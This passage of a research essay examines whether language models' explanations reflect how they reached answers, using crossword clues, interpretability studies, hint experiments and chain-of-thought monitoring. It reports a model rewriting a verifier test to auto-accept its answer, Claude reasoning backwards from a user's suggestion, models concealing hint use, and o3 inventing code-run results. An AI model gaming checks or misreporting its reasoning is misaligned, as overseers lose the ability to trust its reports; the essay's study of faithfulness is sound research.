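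Claude's token counts support Chatterjee's view that the search for wordplay happens mostly in hidden reasoning. Claude generated 1,325 tokens on average even when the prompt asked for only a word and a number, so nearly all of them must have been hidden. Call the clue x, the hidden reasoning h, the explanation z and the answer y. The two orders are then:

- explanation first: z comes from p(z | x, h), then y from p(y | x, h, z);
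- answer first: y comes from p(y | x, h), then z from p(z | x, h, y).

Equal accuracy in both orders suggests that the explanation z adds little to the answer y once the model has its hidden reasoning h. The experiment doesn't show whether z is accurate or invented, because z depends on h in either order and could be a true report of it in both.

To find out, someone would have to compare the explanations with the hidden reasoning, and then check that the hidden reasoning produced the answers. Chatterjee graded only the answers. The prompt included the instruction "explain how you arrived at the answer". Literally, this is a request for an account of the process, but a crossword solver would normally read it as a request to show how the wordplay gives the answer. A model that shows the wordplay can write a sound explanation without reporting how it found the answer. Darmok also gave an explanation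 for every clue at the championship, but its perfect score of 210 applies to the answers, and nobody has reported how many of the explanations were sound.

With a larger token allowance, Gemini 4 Argon got 268 of 270 clues right on the three hardest puzzles. Both errors were on the clue "Setting last of puzzles put out by Times in competition (7)". "Competition" gives CONTEST, and replacing its S (the "last of puzzles") with X (the "times" sign) gives CONTEXT, which means "setting". Each time, the model identified CONTEST and the change from S to X, but answered CONTEST. A reader who checked only the wordplay would have missed the error. The model may have reached CONTEXT and slipped when writing the answer, or it may have settled on CONTEST before it noticed the substitution.

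### When mistakes become rare

High accuracy leaves fewer false explanations to catch and makes their absence less informative. The audit of GPT-4 Turbo couldn't show how many answers came from the definition alone, and an audit of a much better model could show even less. Suppose such a model gives a sound explanation of the wordplay for 99 percent of the answers it got from the definition alone, and for 99 percent of those it got by using the wordplay. Then 1 percent of its explanations would be unsound whether it always used the wordplay or never did, and checking more clues wouldn't help the auditor tell which.

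Current models still offer answers that seem to come from the definition alone. In the championship final, the answer to "An exam shortened with new master on friendly terms (5,5)" was MATES RATES, but Claude first proposed FIRST NAMES with a confidence of 78. Darmok only accepts answers from Claude with a confidence of at least 85, so it ignored this one.

An auditor looking for false explanations could start with slow answers. Chatterjee gave Gemini more time on 200 calls that it had failed to finish in 90 seconds. Of the 55 answers that took between 90 and 180 seconds, 21 were right, but the median stated confidence was 99. The auditor could also check answers with unusual spellings. In an advanced puzzle, the wordplay CARD + A + MUM gives the rare spelling CARDAMUM, but the models answered CARDAMOM, just as they had preferred HOLLOA to HALLOA. If a model gives the familiar spelling but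 cites the correct wordplay, its answer and explanation differ by one letter.

An auditor can also give a model a wrong answer and ask it to justify it. In Chatterjee's trial of the wordplay verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to justify LORD PALMERSTON as the answer to a clue whose real answer was CHAMBERLAINSHIP. It divided the name into LORD, PALM, ER and STON, which spells the name but doesn't explain how the clue leads to it. For GO SPARE, the right answer to another clue, the model found the correct anagram, but the verifier rejected its proof. The model eventually replaced one of the verifier's tests with code that automatically accepted "GO SPARE". These cases show what a model will write when asked to defend an answer it was given, which may differ from what it writes about its own answer.

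The argument from impossibility has also weakened, because it works only if the model didn't spell the word out in hidden reasoning. A critic may find hidden spelling hard to rule out with a product like ChatGPT, which may pass a question to a different model without telling the user and has misidentified the model it was running on.

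## How to match an explanation to the computation behind an answer

A model's developer can avoid some of these problems by examining the computation directly. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released by Anthropic in October 2024. Their best-known example is about addition, but it resembles the letter cases because the model gives a right answer and a textbook explanation of how it got there.

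### Adding 36 and 59

A single neuron in a language model typically responds to many unrelated things, so examining neurons one by one reveals little. The researchers instead trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of 30 million *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. They labelled each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For a given prompt, they trace which active features strengthen or weaken which others, discard the weak links and group similar features together. The result is an *attribution graph*, which shows how features connect the prompt to the answer. Because the graph describes the substitute, they treat it as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing or boosting features in Claude itself.

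For 36 + 59, the graph had two main paths. In the first, which estimated the size of the sum, features for adding numbers near 36 and 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. In the second, which worked out the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Claude answered 95, which is the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This explanation is sound, because every step is true and the steps lead to 95, but as far as the tracing shows, it isn't faithful. They traced the answer again in the longer conversation and found the same features as before, and neither of the paths they describe carries a 1. The part about the last digit is closer to what Claude did, since it did in effect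 look up 6 + 9.

They point out that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a different process. A model could easily learn to explain anagrams in the same way.

The researchers also changed one step of an addition and checked whether the output changed to match. The feature for 6 + 9 is active when Claude predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Its last digit matches that of 9 + 9, whereas an edit that merely disturbed the model could have produced any last digit.

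The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the paper concentrates on the successes. It also takes Claude's attention patterns as given, so it can't show why the model used one part of a prompt and ignored another. The addition case is weak evidence of how often an otherwise sound explanation is unfaithful.

### A cosine worked out backwards

Lindsey and colleagues also compared Claude's written reasoning with the computation behind it. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it computing the root. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which was too hard for it to work out directly, it claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have. The graph suggested that it had guessed, though the researchers can't rule out a calculation that their method missed.

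In another version, Claude had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Claude gave the cosine as 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. The graph showed Claude working backwards from the user's answer, and suppressing the features for "4", "5" or dividing by 5 moved its response away from 0.8.

Checking the arithmetic might not have exposed this, because the cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8. Changing the user's suggestion exposed it, because Claude's reasoning then ended at the new suggestion. On the square-root problem, Claude got the right answer whatever the user suggested. Anyone can run this part of the test, since changing the suggestion doesn't require seeing inside the model.

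### Whether the explanation used the cause

When an explanation comes after the answer, we can also ask whether the computation that wrote the explanation used whatever produced the answer. Eftekharizadeh designed his experiment with the expert's opinion to investigate this. In Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, the sentence in which the expert named a wrong option strongly swayed the answers, but the explanations rarely credited the expert.

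He then fixed the model's answer to the option the expert had named and asked the model why it had chosen that option, so that edits inside the model could affect only the explanation. He used three common kinds of evidence that a model uses a piece of information, each with its own control.

*Attribution* means disabling or replacing parts of the network one at a time to find which matter most. Some parts matter for producing any fluent text, so a few parts can account for most of the effect on the explanation without carrying the expert's opinion. Eftekharizadeh compared the top parts with random ones of the same kind in the same layers. The top parts had 1.85 times the effect of the random ones, below the threshold of 2 he had set in advance, and the effect was also too small compared with its variability.

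*Transfer of activations* uses activation patching to copy vectors from the computation of the answer into the computation of the explanation. This changed the model's predictions by 0.194 on the study's measure. Copying vectors from a run in which the expert had named a different option changed them by almost as much, 0.189. Nearly all of the change therefore came from inserting vectors from another computation, whichever option they represented.

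Information is *decodable* if a researcher can read it from the model's vectors. Eftekharizadeh could predict almost perfectly how the vectors would change with the expert's choice, with an R² of 0.94 to 0.97. But the expert's sentence was still in the prompt, so some trace of it in the vectors was to be expected. To test whether the explanation used this information, he removed the part of one vector that pointed in the decoded direction. He then measured how far the model's prediction for the start of the explanation moved, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the expert's choice.

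The largest effect was 0.0028, in Llama-3.2-3B. It was clearly larger than the effect of removing a random direction typical of the model's vectors, and would have looked like a positive result if that had been the only control. Eftekharizadeh also fitted a direction with the same procedure after scrambling the labels for which options the expert had named. This direction should contain no information about the expert's choice, but removing it reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. The result therefore failed his rule, which required the control to reproduce less than half of the effect, with the whole 95 percent confidence interval below half.

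Qwen3-1.7B showed no detectable effect, and the effect in Qwen3-8B was about 0.01% of the full change. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed when he replaced the information about the expert's choice instead of removing it. The effect was only 0.00047, and the size of the edit could explain why it had more effect than the scrambled-label and random edits, since it was about three times as large as the first and twelve times as large as the second. Replacing the expert's choice also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer, so the explanation may have responded to the disagreement.

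Eftekharizadeh concludes only that his tests did not show that the explanations used the expert's opinion. I think the tests are also weak evidence that the explanations didn't use it. He edited one vector in one layer, so the model could still draw on the expert's sentence through every other position in the prompt when it wrote the explanation. If it did, the edit would change very little.

The same problem would arise with an anagram, because the letters of a name stay in the prompt and the model can retrieve them again after an edit.

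### Comparing an explanation's concepts with internal vectors

*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the concepts an explanation mentions played a part inside the model. Another language model lists these concepts, and the researchers then test each one inside the model that gave the answer. The faithfulness score is the share of concepts that pass.

Suppose a model has to name the home country of the director of *Persona*. It answers "Sweden" and explains that Ingmar Bergman directed the film. Bergman's name isn't in the question, so the researchers turn the model's vectors at the film's title into words and look for his name there. If it appears, they count the explanation as faithful.

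By this measure, 68.8 percent of Gemma-2-27B's explanations were faithful when its answer was correct, and 60.2 percent when it was wrong. The smallest Gemma model's explanations were faithful less often for correct answers (48.4 percent) than for wrong ones (57.6 percent). Across the four models tested, the technique detected the right intermediate step for only 48 to 65 percent of correct answers. Either the models often went straight from a title like *Persona* to Sweden, or the technique missed the step.

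Finding Bergman in the vectors shows that the model represented him, but the model could still have reached the answer "Sweden" another way. In tests on classifying news and legal texts, Bhan and colleagues remove a concept from the vectors and measure how the probability of the model's answer changes. This gives causal evidence, but their score doesn't subtract the effect of removing a scrambled direction, which accounted for most of the measured change in Llama-3.2-3B.

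The method needs some changes for anagrams. If a model explains BERT as an anagram of "Bret", finding "Bret" in its vectors doesn't support the explanation, because the word is in the clue. The equivalent of Bergman would be the separate letters, but finding those wouldn't show that the model rearranged them. The important claim in an anagram explanation is that the model performed an operation, and a list of concepts doesn't include operations.

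### Do these tests suit explanations written by models?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing faithfulness tests don't suit the explanations that language models write about themselves. Many of the tests change the input and see whether the answer changes. According to the paper, such tests rely on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg had identified, and all three fail for language models:

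- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. But even one model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt.
- Similar inputs lead to similar answers only if the reasoning is similar. But removing a comma can change a model's answer.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. But a model may ignore the input and answer from what it already knows, or refuse because the changed text looks unnatural.

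These are good reasons to distrust a single comparison between two prompts, but a tester can address most of them by running each prompt many times, measuring how much harmless rewording changes the answer, and using changed inputs that look as natural as the original. The point about ignoring the input partly supports such tests, as Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves say. If a model attributes its answer to certain words but gives the same answer without them, its explanation is probably unfaithful.

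Their argument that models have no access to the processes that produce their answers also seems too strong as a general claim. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained models to predict the results of interpretability experiments. One task was to describe which texts activate a given feature of Llama-3.1-8B. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained to do this scored 76.2 out of 100 on unseen features, while looking up the most similar feature in the training set scored 58.5. Qwen3-8B, trained to explain the same Llama model, scored 70.3.

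This suggests that a model can learn to describe its own internals, with some advantage over outsiders. But ordinary models don't have this training, and the trained ones can only be as accurate as the experiments they learned from. Li and colleagues also trained models to predict whether removing a hint would change an answer. In a similar test for anagrams, a model would predict its answer to a clue with different letters, which is easier to check than an account of how it solved the clue.

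### Giving models the letters

Comparing models that do and don't receive letters can help show whether letters matter to an answer, and the comparison is fairest when the models are otherwise the same. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* describes such a pair, with about 800 million parameters each and trained on the same text in the same order. One model looks up a vector for each token. The other also looks up a vector for each of the token's first 16 bytes and adjusts these for position, so that "on" and "no" get different totals. It then adds up the byte vectors and averages the total with the token's vector.

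The extra spelling raised accuracy at counting letters from 12.6 to 27.4 percent, and at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3 to 16.2 percent. Neither model could reverse a single word, and both usually wrote it forwards. If the second model claimed to have counted the letters, that claim would still deserve suspicion, even though its input contained them.

Another approach is to train a model to keep each letter in a known place. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this with a small version of T5 in *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models*. The model's vectors have 512 numbers, and the researchers assigned 16 to each letter of a token. If the task is to reverse a string, for example, they run the model on "abc" and "def" and copy the numbers for d over the numbers for c. They then train the model to answer "dba" instead of "cba", so it learns to treat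 those 16 numbers as the letter.

In one of their tests, the models unscrambled words. When the scrambled words were made of tokens seen in training, ordinary T5 scored 97.8 percent and the new version 99.0. On unseen tokens, ordinary T5 scored 2.9 percent, the new version 72.6, and ByT5, a related model that reads bytes, 74.7. For the unseen tokens, the researchers filled in the new version's letters themselves, using averages from other words, so its 72.6 percent shows what the model can do once someone supplies the letters. The new version is useful for testing explanations mainly because researchers know where the letters are and can change one of them.

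Models that read bytes receive every letter of a word. In the smallest pair that Wang and colleagues trained, the byte model spelled 99.8 percent of words correctly and the token model 51.7 percent. The difference can be much smaller in large models. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that after a 27-billion-parameter model was converted to bytes, its average score on CUTE rose from 75.2 to 84.0 percent when it answered directly, but only from 89.4 to 91.2 percent when it could reason first. This fits the evidence that a token model can make up for much of its disadvantage by spelling words out.

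A model that receives every letter may still not use them well. The byte model in *From Bytes to Ideas* correctly judged whether a word contains a given letter only 59.8 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the comparable token model scored 66.7. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) reports that much depends on the attention layers, which pass information between positions. Models whose attention worked on single characters did much better on CUTE than models whose attention worked mostly on whole words.

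### Testing one anagram

No published study seems to have combined these methods to test explanations of letter tasks. Rozner and colleagues changed the letters in clues but collected no explanations, while Eftekharizadeh tested explanations but not letter tasks. A combined test could use an open model and clues like this invented one:

"Confused, Elmo finds an animal (4)"

The answer is MOLE. The definition also fits BEAR, LION, WOLF and GOAT, so a model is unlikely to choose MOLE from the definition alone. The tester should confirm this by repeatedly giving the model only "An animal (4)", and should also check that it can spell "Elmo". A real test would need dozens of clues, because a model might get any one clue right for an odd reason.

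Next, the tester records the answer and then asks for an explanation, with the same wording and many repetitions. Any reasoning before the answer should be switched off, or the tester should save it and test it separately. Eftekharizadeh had to switch off the thinking mode of his Qwen3 models, which would otherwise have written more reasoning in place of an after-the-fact explanation. Suppose the model answers MOLE in 80 of 100 runs, compared with 1 in 200 for the definition alone, and explains, "I rearranged the letters E, L, M and O." (All the results in this example are invented.)

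The letters match and their order has changed, so the explanation is sound. An explanation that cited an anagram of "animal" would have been unsound, and the tester would already have reason to doubt it. Passing this check is only weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model that had memorized the answer from a similar clue could produce the same explanation.

The tester then changes the name and leaves the rest of the clue alone:

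| Name in the clue | Answer if the model uses the letters | Answer if it uses associations with the name |
|---|---|---|
| Elmo | MOLE | MOLE, if it has seen a similar clue |
| Olem | MOLE | No particular animal |
| Elsa | SEAL | LION, after the lioness in *Born Free* |
| Elmu | MULE | MOLE, if it reads the name as a misspelling of Elmo |

Answers that match the middle column support the explanation. If the model answers LION for "Elsa" and claims to have rearranged the letters, that explanation is false and the one for "Elmo" becomes doubtful. The tester should also try "Mixed up" in place of "Confused". If this changes the answer nearly as often as changing the name does, the results are weak evidence for or against the explanation.

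The tester can vary access to the letters by typing the name as "E l m o", or by comparing a pair of models like the ones with and without extra spelling. If easier access improves the model's performance on anagram clues but not on ordinary definitions, that suggests the model needs the letters for anagrams and had trouble getting them from normal tokens. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because the model may already have had the letters, may be confused by the spaced format, or may not use letters at all. Comparing two models can make one kind of explanation more or less likely for models of that type, but it can't show how either one reached a particular answer.

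The most direct test is to change a letter in the model's internal representation while leaving the clue as "Elmo". Changing the o to a u should change the answer from MOLE to MULE, much as replacing 6 + 9 with 9 + 9 changed 1995 to 1998. The tester could find a suitable edit by collecting two groups of tokens with matching lengths, one with an o but no u and the other with a u but no o, and subtracting the first group's average vector from the second's.

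*Character Information in Language Models* gives some guidance on where to make the edit. The researchers probed 16 open models for facts such as a word's last letter, first with the word in a sentence that asked nothing about it and then in a question about it. For the three facts they could read from the word in every model, about 70 percent of the information was already in the token's embedding. The question added information late in the network, at the position where the model answers, and added more in larger models. The tester should therefore try edits at both the name and the answer position, using one set of clues to choose the exact places and another to test them.

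The tester should compare the edit with controls of the same size, including one made by the same procedure but with the "o" and "u" labels scrambled. Suppose the real edit raises the rate of MULE by 40 percentage points and the scrambled one raises it by 8. The control reproduces a fifth of the effect, and the other 32 points seem to depend on the letters. If the scrambled edit raised the rate by 28 points, it would reproduce 70 percent of the effect, about as much as in Llama-3.2-3B, and the result wouldn't support the explanation. The tester should also ask which television programme Elmo appears in. If the edit changes that answer too, it has probably damaged the model's representation of the whole name.

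If the answer stays MOLE, the tester can ask the edited model to spell the name. If it still writes E-l-m-o, it has kept or recovered the original letter, so the edit failed and the result isn't evidence for or against the explanation. If it writes E-l-m-u but still answers MOLE, the letters it uses for spelling apparently don't determine its answer to the clue. That would be evidence against the explanation, though the model might keep a separate copy of the letters for solving anagrams.

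All of these edits test whether the explanation is true of the answer, but not whether the explanation drew on the same letters. To test the latter, the tester would fix the answer at MOLE, make the edit, and see whether the explanation now lists E, L, M and U as the rearranged letters. If it still lists E, L, M and O, the model may have read them from the clue again or reproduced what people usually write about anagrams. The explanation could then be correct even though it used nothing from the original computation.

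## Whether the findings hold for other kinds of explanation

Letter tasks mostly expose steps that a model claims to have taken but didn't, such as counting the letters of a word. Most other research on faithfulness looks for causes that the explanation omits, usually by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the model mentions it. The explanations in Eftekharizadeh's experiment omitted a cause of this kind, the expert whose opinion had changed the answer.

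### Added steps and omitted causes

An explanation can have either fault without the other. Suppose a model got BERT from the definition ("a language model") and the length, and never used the letters of "Bret". It could explain its answer in several ways:

| Explanation | Stated causes that were real | Real causes stated |
|---|---|---|
| "It's an anagram of 'Bret'." | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
| "It fits the definition." | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
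| "It fits the definition and the length, and it's an anagram of 'Bret'." | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 |

A model that explains less will tend to add fewer steps and omit more causes, so a change in style alone could move the rates of additions and omissions in opposite directions. For example, "It fits the definition" omits the length without adding anything, and the longest explanation includes every cause but adds an anagram that played no part.

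The rates also have different denominators. The omission rate in a hint study covers only the answers that the hint changed. If a hint changes 10 answers out of 100 and the model mentions it in 4 of those 10, the omission rate is 60 percent, although only 6 of the 100 explanations omit a hint that mattered. Such a study doesn't check whether the explanations contain invented steps. Saha and colleagues' audit of crossword explanations looked for false steps but could not detect unmentioned causes.

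The two faults might still have the same cause. People who write up a solution usually describe their working and seldom admit to taking a hint, so a model that imitates them would both add steps and omit hints. The rates of the two faults would then rise together, but nobody seems to have measured both on the same models.

### Hints that change the answer

Hint studies began with Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts containing a bias, for instance by reordering the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". The models often followed the bias to a wrong answer, then wrote reasoning to support it without mentioning the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent on 13 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult questions for language models. On a task about social bias,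 the models justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype.

A pattern in the examples is subtle enough that a person might follow it without noticing. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used more explicit hints and newer models. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, they added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and graduate-level science. A hint might be a user's opinion, a line of metadata containing the answer, or a piece of grading code that accepts only one option. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. In another experiment, reinforcement learning (training by reward) made models exploit hints more often, but they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

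Multiple-choice questions can make models look less faithful than they are, because models sometimes guess correctly. METR, which evaluates AI models, raises this problem in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. It discusses an earlier version of the test, which Anthropic ran for Claude 3.7's system card (the report a developer publishes with a model). Anthropic took questions the model had got wrong, added a hint, and assumed that any answer that was now right came from the hint. But the model may have got some of them right by luck. Suppose it uses the hint on 20 questions and admits it on 10. If it also guesses 10 others correctly, the researchers count 30 uses of the hint and calculate that the model admitted 33 percent of them, when it really admitted 50 percent. METR notes that Anthropic's later research tries to correct for guessing but may not always succeed.

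Young repeated the test on 12 open models and found that they acknowledged hints at rates from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across all the models, they acknowledged 53.9 percent of hints that appealed to someone's opinion and 35.5 percent of hints that relied on consistency. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

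In Young's study, a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young thinks the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress any mention of it in the answer. The simpler explanation is that a final answer is a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning, including mentions of the hint. Either way, the gap matters to people who see only the final answer, as many users of current products do.

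We can't learn much from these results about whether the models invented steps. If a model takes an answer from the metadata and then derives it with a false formula, its explanation both omits the metadata and invents steps, but a hint study records only the omission. The study would record the same omission if the formula were correct and the model had really worked through it as a check.

### Contradictions without hints

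*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) looks for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions, because planted hints are artificial. The researchers asked 15 models questions in pairs, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A. Exactly one answer in each pair should be "yes". As with swapping the name in an anagram clue, the change to the question determines how the answer should change.

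Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had to compare the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. One of those attempts reasoned correctly from the hemispheres. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. One of those argued, instead of using the hemispheres, that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

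The researchers generated ten answers to each question. They called a pair unfaithful if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" on that whole group of questions, and the less accurate version was the one where this leaning gave the wrong answer. The percentages of unfaithful pairs, out of 4,834, included:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs (%) |
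|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 1.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 0.04 |

Earlier versions of the paper reported rates from 3.2 to 19.6 percent. The rates fell because the researchers removed more questions on which answering "no" to both versions could be reasonable. They estimate that about 2 percent of the remaining questions are ambiguous, which is higher than the rate for most of the models in the lower half of the table. An ambiguous pair doesn't always produce contradictory answers, but I would treat the differences among these models as uncertain.

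Contradictory answers might also come from faulty recall. Changing the order of two films in a question might make a model recall a different release date, and it would then reason faithfully from the wrong date. This might explain the 52 percent of unfaithful pairs in the median model where the facts were inconsistent but the argument stayed the same. Arcuschin and colleagues think instead that the models choose their facts to suit the answer, partly because probes could detect some of the leaning towards "yes" or "no" before the reasoning began. Faulty recall can't explain another 18 percent of pairs, where the argument changed but the facts didn't.

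The same paper includes a closer match to "I counted the letters". The researchers collected correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and looked for plainly invalid steps that the model presented as valid. In one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It tried one example for n = 2, which failed, then claimed a "careful examination of the constraints" and concluded that no solution exists for any n of 2 or more. The conclusion is correct, but the written reasoning contains no such examination. Extended reasoning, where Claude might have done one, was turned off.

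When asked about this step in a separate conversation, Claude judged it invalid. Models with extended reasoning took such shortcuts about 17 percentage points less often than similar models without it. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models also mention hints significantly more often than ordinary models do. Both shortcuts and unmentioned hints may become rarer as models learn to reason at length, though this wouldn't let anyone calculate one rate from the other.

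### Explanations that help predict answers

An explanation can omit causes or contain errors and still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' explanations help others predict what the models will do. Eighteen models read short descriptions, such as one of a patient who might have heart disease, and gave a yes-or-no prediction and an explanation. Five other models then guessed the first model's answer about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The two patients came from real data and differed in at most two features.

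If A is the accuracy of the guesses without the explanation and B the accuracy with it, the score is

(B − A) / (1 − A),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If it raises accuracy from 80 to 85 percent, for instance, it delivers a quarter of the possible 20 points. The models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 11.0 and 36.5 percent. The absolute gains were 3.8 to 10.8 points.

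Explanations written by other models that had given the same answer were less helpful than the model's own, even when the other models were stronger. This is good evidence that the model's own explanations contained some information about how it decided. If they had been only plausible arguments for the answer, a stronger model should have written them at least as well.

But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between letting a car continue straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It went straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

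Prediction is a good test of explanations that cite a principle or weigh several factors, but a poor test of those that describe a procedure. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 would help someone predict its next sum, even though the tracing found no carrying. For letter tasks, an explanation may not improve predictions at all. A predictor that can count the r's in a word would already predict that a good model will answer correctly, so "I counted the r's" would score near zero whether or not it was true.

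Mayne and colleagues designed their measure partly because tests that depend on models' mistakes stop working as models improve, as many letter tasks already have. Their measure also works on questions without a clear right answer, since it compares the explanation with the model's later behaviour.

### Finding hints in the reasoning

METR asked how much a careful reader can learn from a model's reasoning when that reasoning doesn't explicitly mention using a clue. It replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard math problems whose answers were whole numbers, so the models couldn't easily guess them. It wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. Some gave the answer, while others required the model to solve a riddle in an email and add 4.

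METR first measured how well each model could work out a clue without writing anything. Some clues were so hard that the models could solve them only by reasoning in writing. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found just three in which a model may have neither shown the steps for solving the clue nor mentioned using it.

This result rests on the same premise as the argument about counting letters, that a model must write something down to complete the task. METR infers that a model that completed the task must have written it down. A critic of "I checked each of the forty letters" uses the same premise to argue that a model that wrote nothing can't have done the task that way. Both inferences depend on the evidence that the model needed to write.

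The models often didn't mention easy clues, so METR had o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, and judge whether the solver had used a clue, without seeing the clue itself. This detector caught 99.3 percent of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2 percent of those that didn't. Even on the easiest clues, it caught 99 percent on average. A model can leave enough evidence for a reader to tell that it used a clue, even if it doesn't mention the clue.

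The conditions made detection somewhat easier. METR used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85 percent of the time. It also compared runs on problems that the model couldn't solve honestly with runs on those it could. A right answer without the necessary working is suspicious only on a hard problem, because a model might skip the working on an easy one anyway.

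The error rates would also matter more if hint use were rare. If 100 out of 10,000 runs used a hint, the detector would flag about 99 of them, but it would also flag 3.8 percent of the rest, or about 376 runs. Only 21 percent of the flagged runs would have used a hint. That is still much better than the 1 percent expected from choosing runs at random, but it wouldn't be enough to show that a model used a hint in a particular run.

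### Whether the evidence is overstated

The blogger nostalgebraist argued in 2024 that *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). The post makes several objections, some stronger than others.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. If it didn't, the reasoning had apparently made little difference. nostalgebraist compares this to asking someone which language people speak in Paris, forcing them to say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and then letting them finish the sentence. If they still answered "French", the experiment would treat that as evidence that their reasoning made little difference.

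An unchanged answer doesn't always mean that an explanation is unfaithful. The model may have written an accurate account of something it had already worked out, and Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning can come after the decision and still be faithful. This also applies to the test that changes letters in a written spelling. If a model still answers "three" after someone deletes an r from its working, it may have noticed the error.

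The objection is weaker against hint studies, because nobody edits the reasoning. nostalgebraist originally described Turpin and colleagues as finding that the answers changed while the reasoning stayed about the same, but later added that this was wrong. The models often wrote new reasoning to support the biased answer. Their final answer could then follow from that reasoning, even though they didn't state why they had written it.

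nostalgebraist also argues that people don't list every influence on their decisions, so we shouldn't expect models to. That excuses omitting minor influences. It doesn't excuse omitting one that changed the answer, especially when the user asked for the reason. And it offers no defence of an added step. If an accountant claims to have checked every invoice and checked none, we don't usually put it down to the limits of introspection.

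The post's best argument is that when a model solves a hard problem in many passes, it has to carry intermediate results forward through the text it writes, and people can read that text. This fits METR's results and also supports written letter counting as a trustworthy method. nostalgebraist is right that unfaithful examples don't make all written reasoning worthless, but the argument doesn't cover answers that need only one pass or explanations a model writes after it has answered, which are the cases where the false claims about letters arise.

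### Claiming to have run code

An outsider can also rule out a model's claim to have run code. A language model produces only text, so to run a program it needs a tool, which is separate software that executes the code and returns the output. If the model had no such tool, or the tool's log is empty, then "I ran this code" is false whatever happened inside the network. This argument is stronger than the one about letters because it doesn't depend on any premise about tokens or forward passes.

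In 2025 the nonprofit Transluce tested o3 and found that it often made things up, especially about code. According to Futurism, when users questioned its invented results, o3 defended them and claimed to use an external computer. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes similar cases in users' conversations. In four, the model presented invented output as the result of running code, and in others it claimed to have opened a link or set a reminder.

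The same paper distinguishes these claims from replies that give the result of a short program without saying where the result came from. The result may well be right, but a user could easily assume that a computer had run the program. Such a reply doesn't describe a procedure, and neither does "There is one r in 'str' and two in 'berry'".

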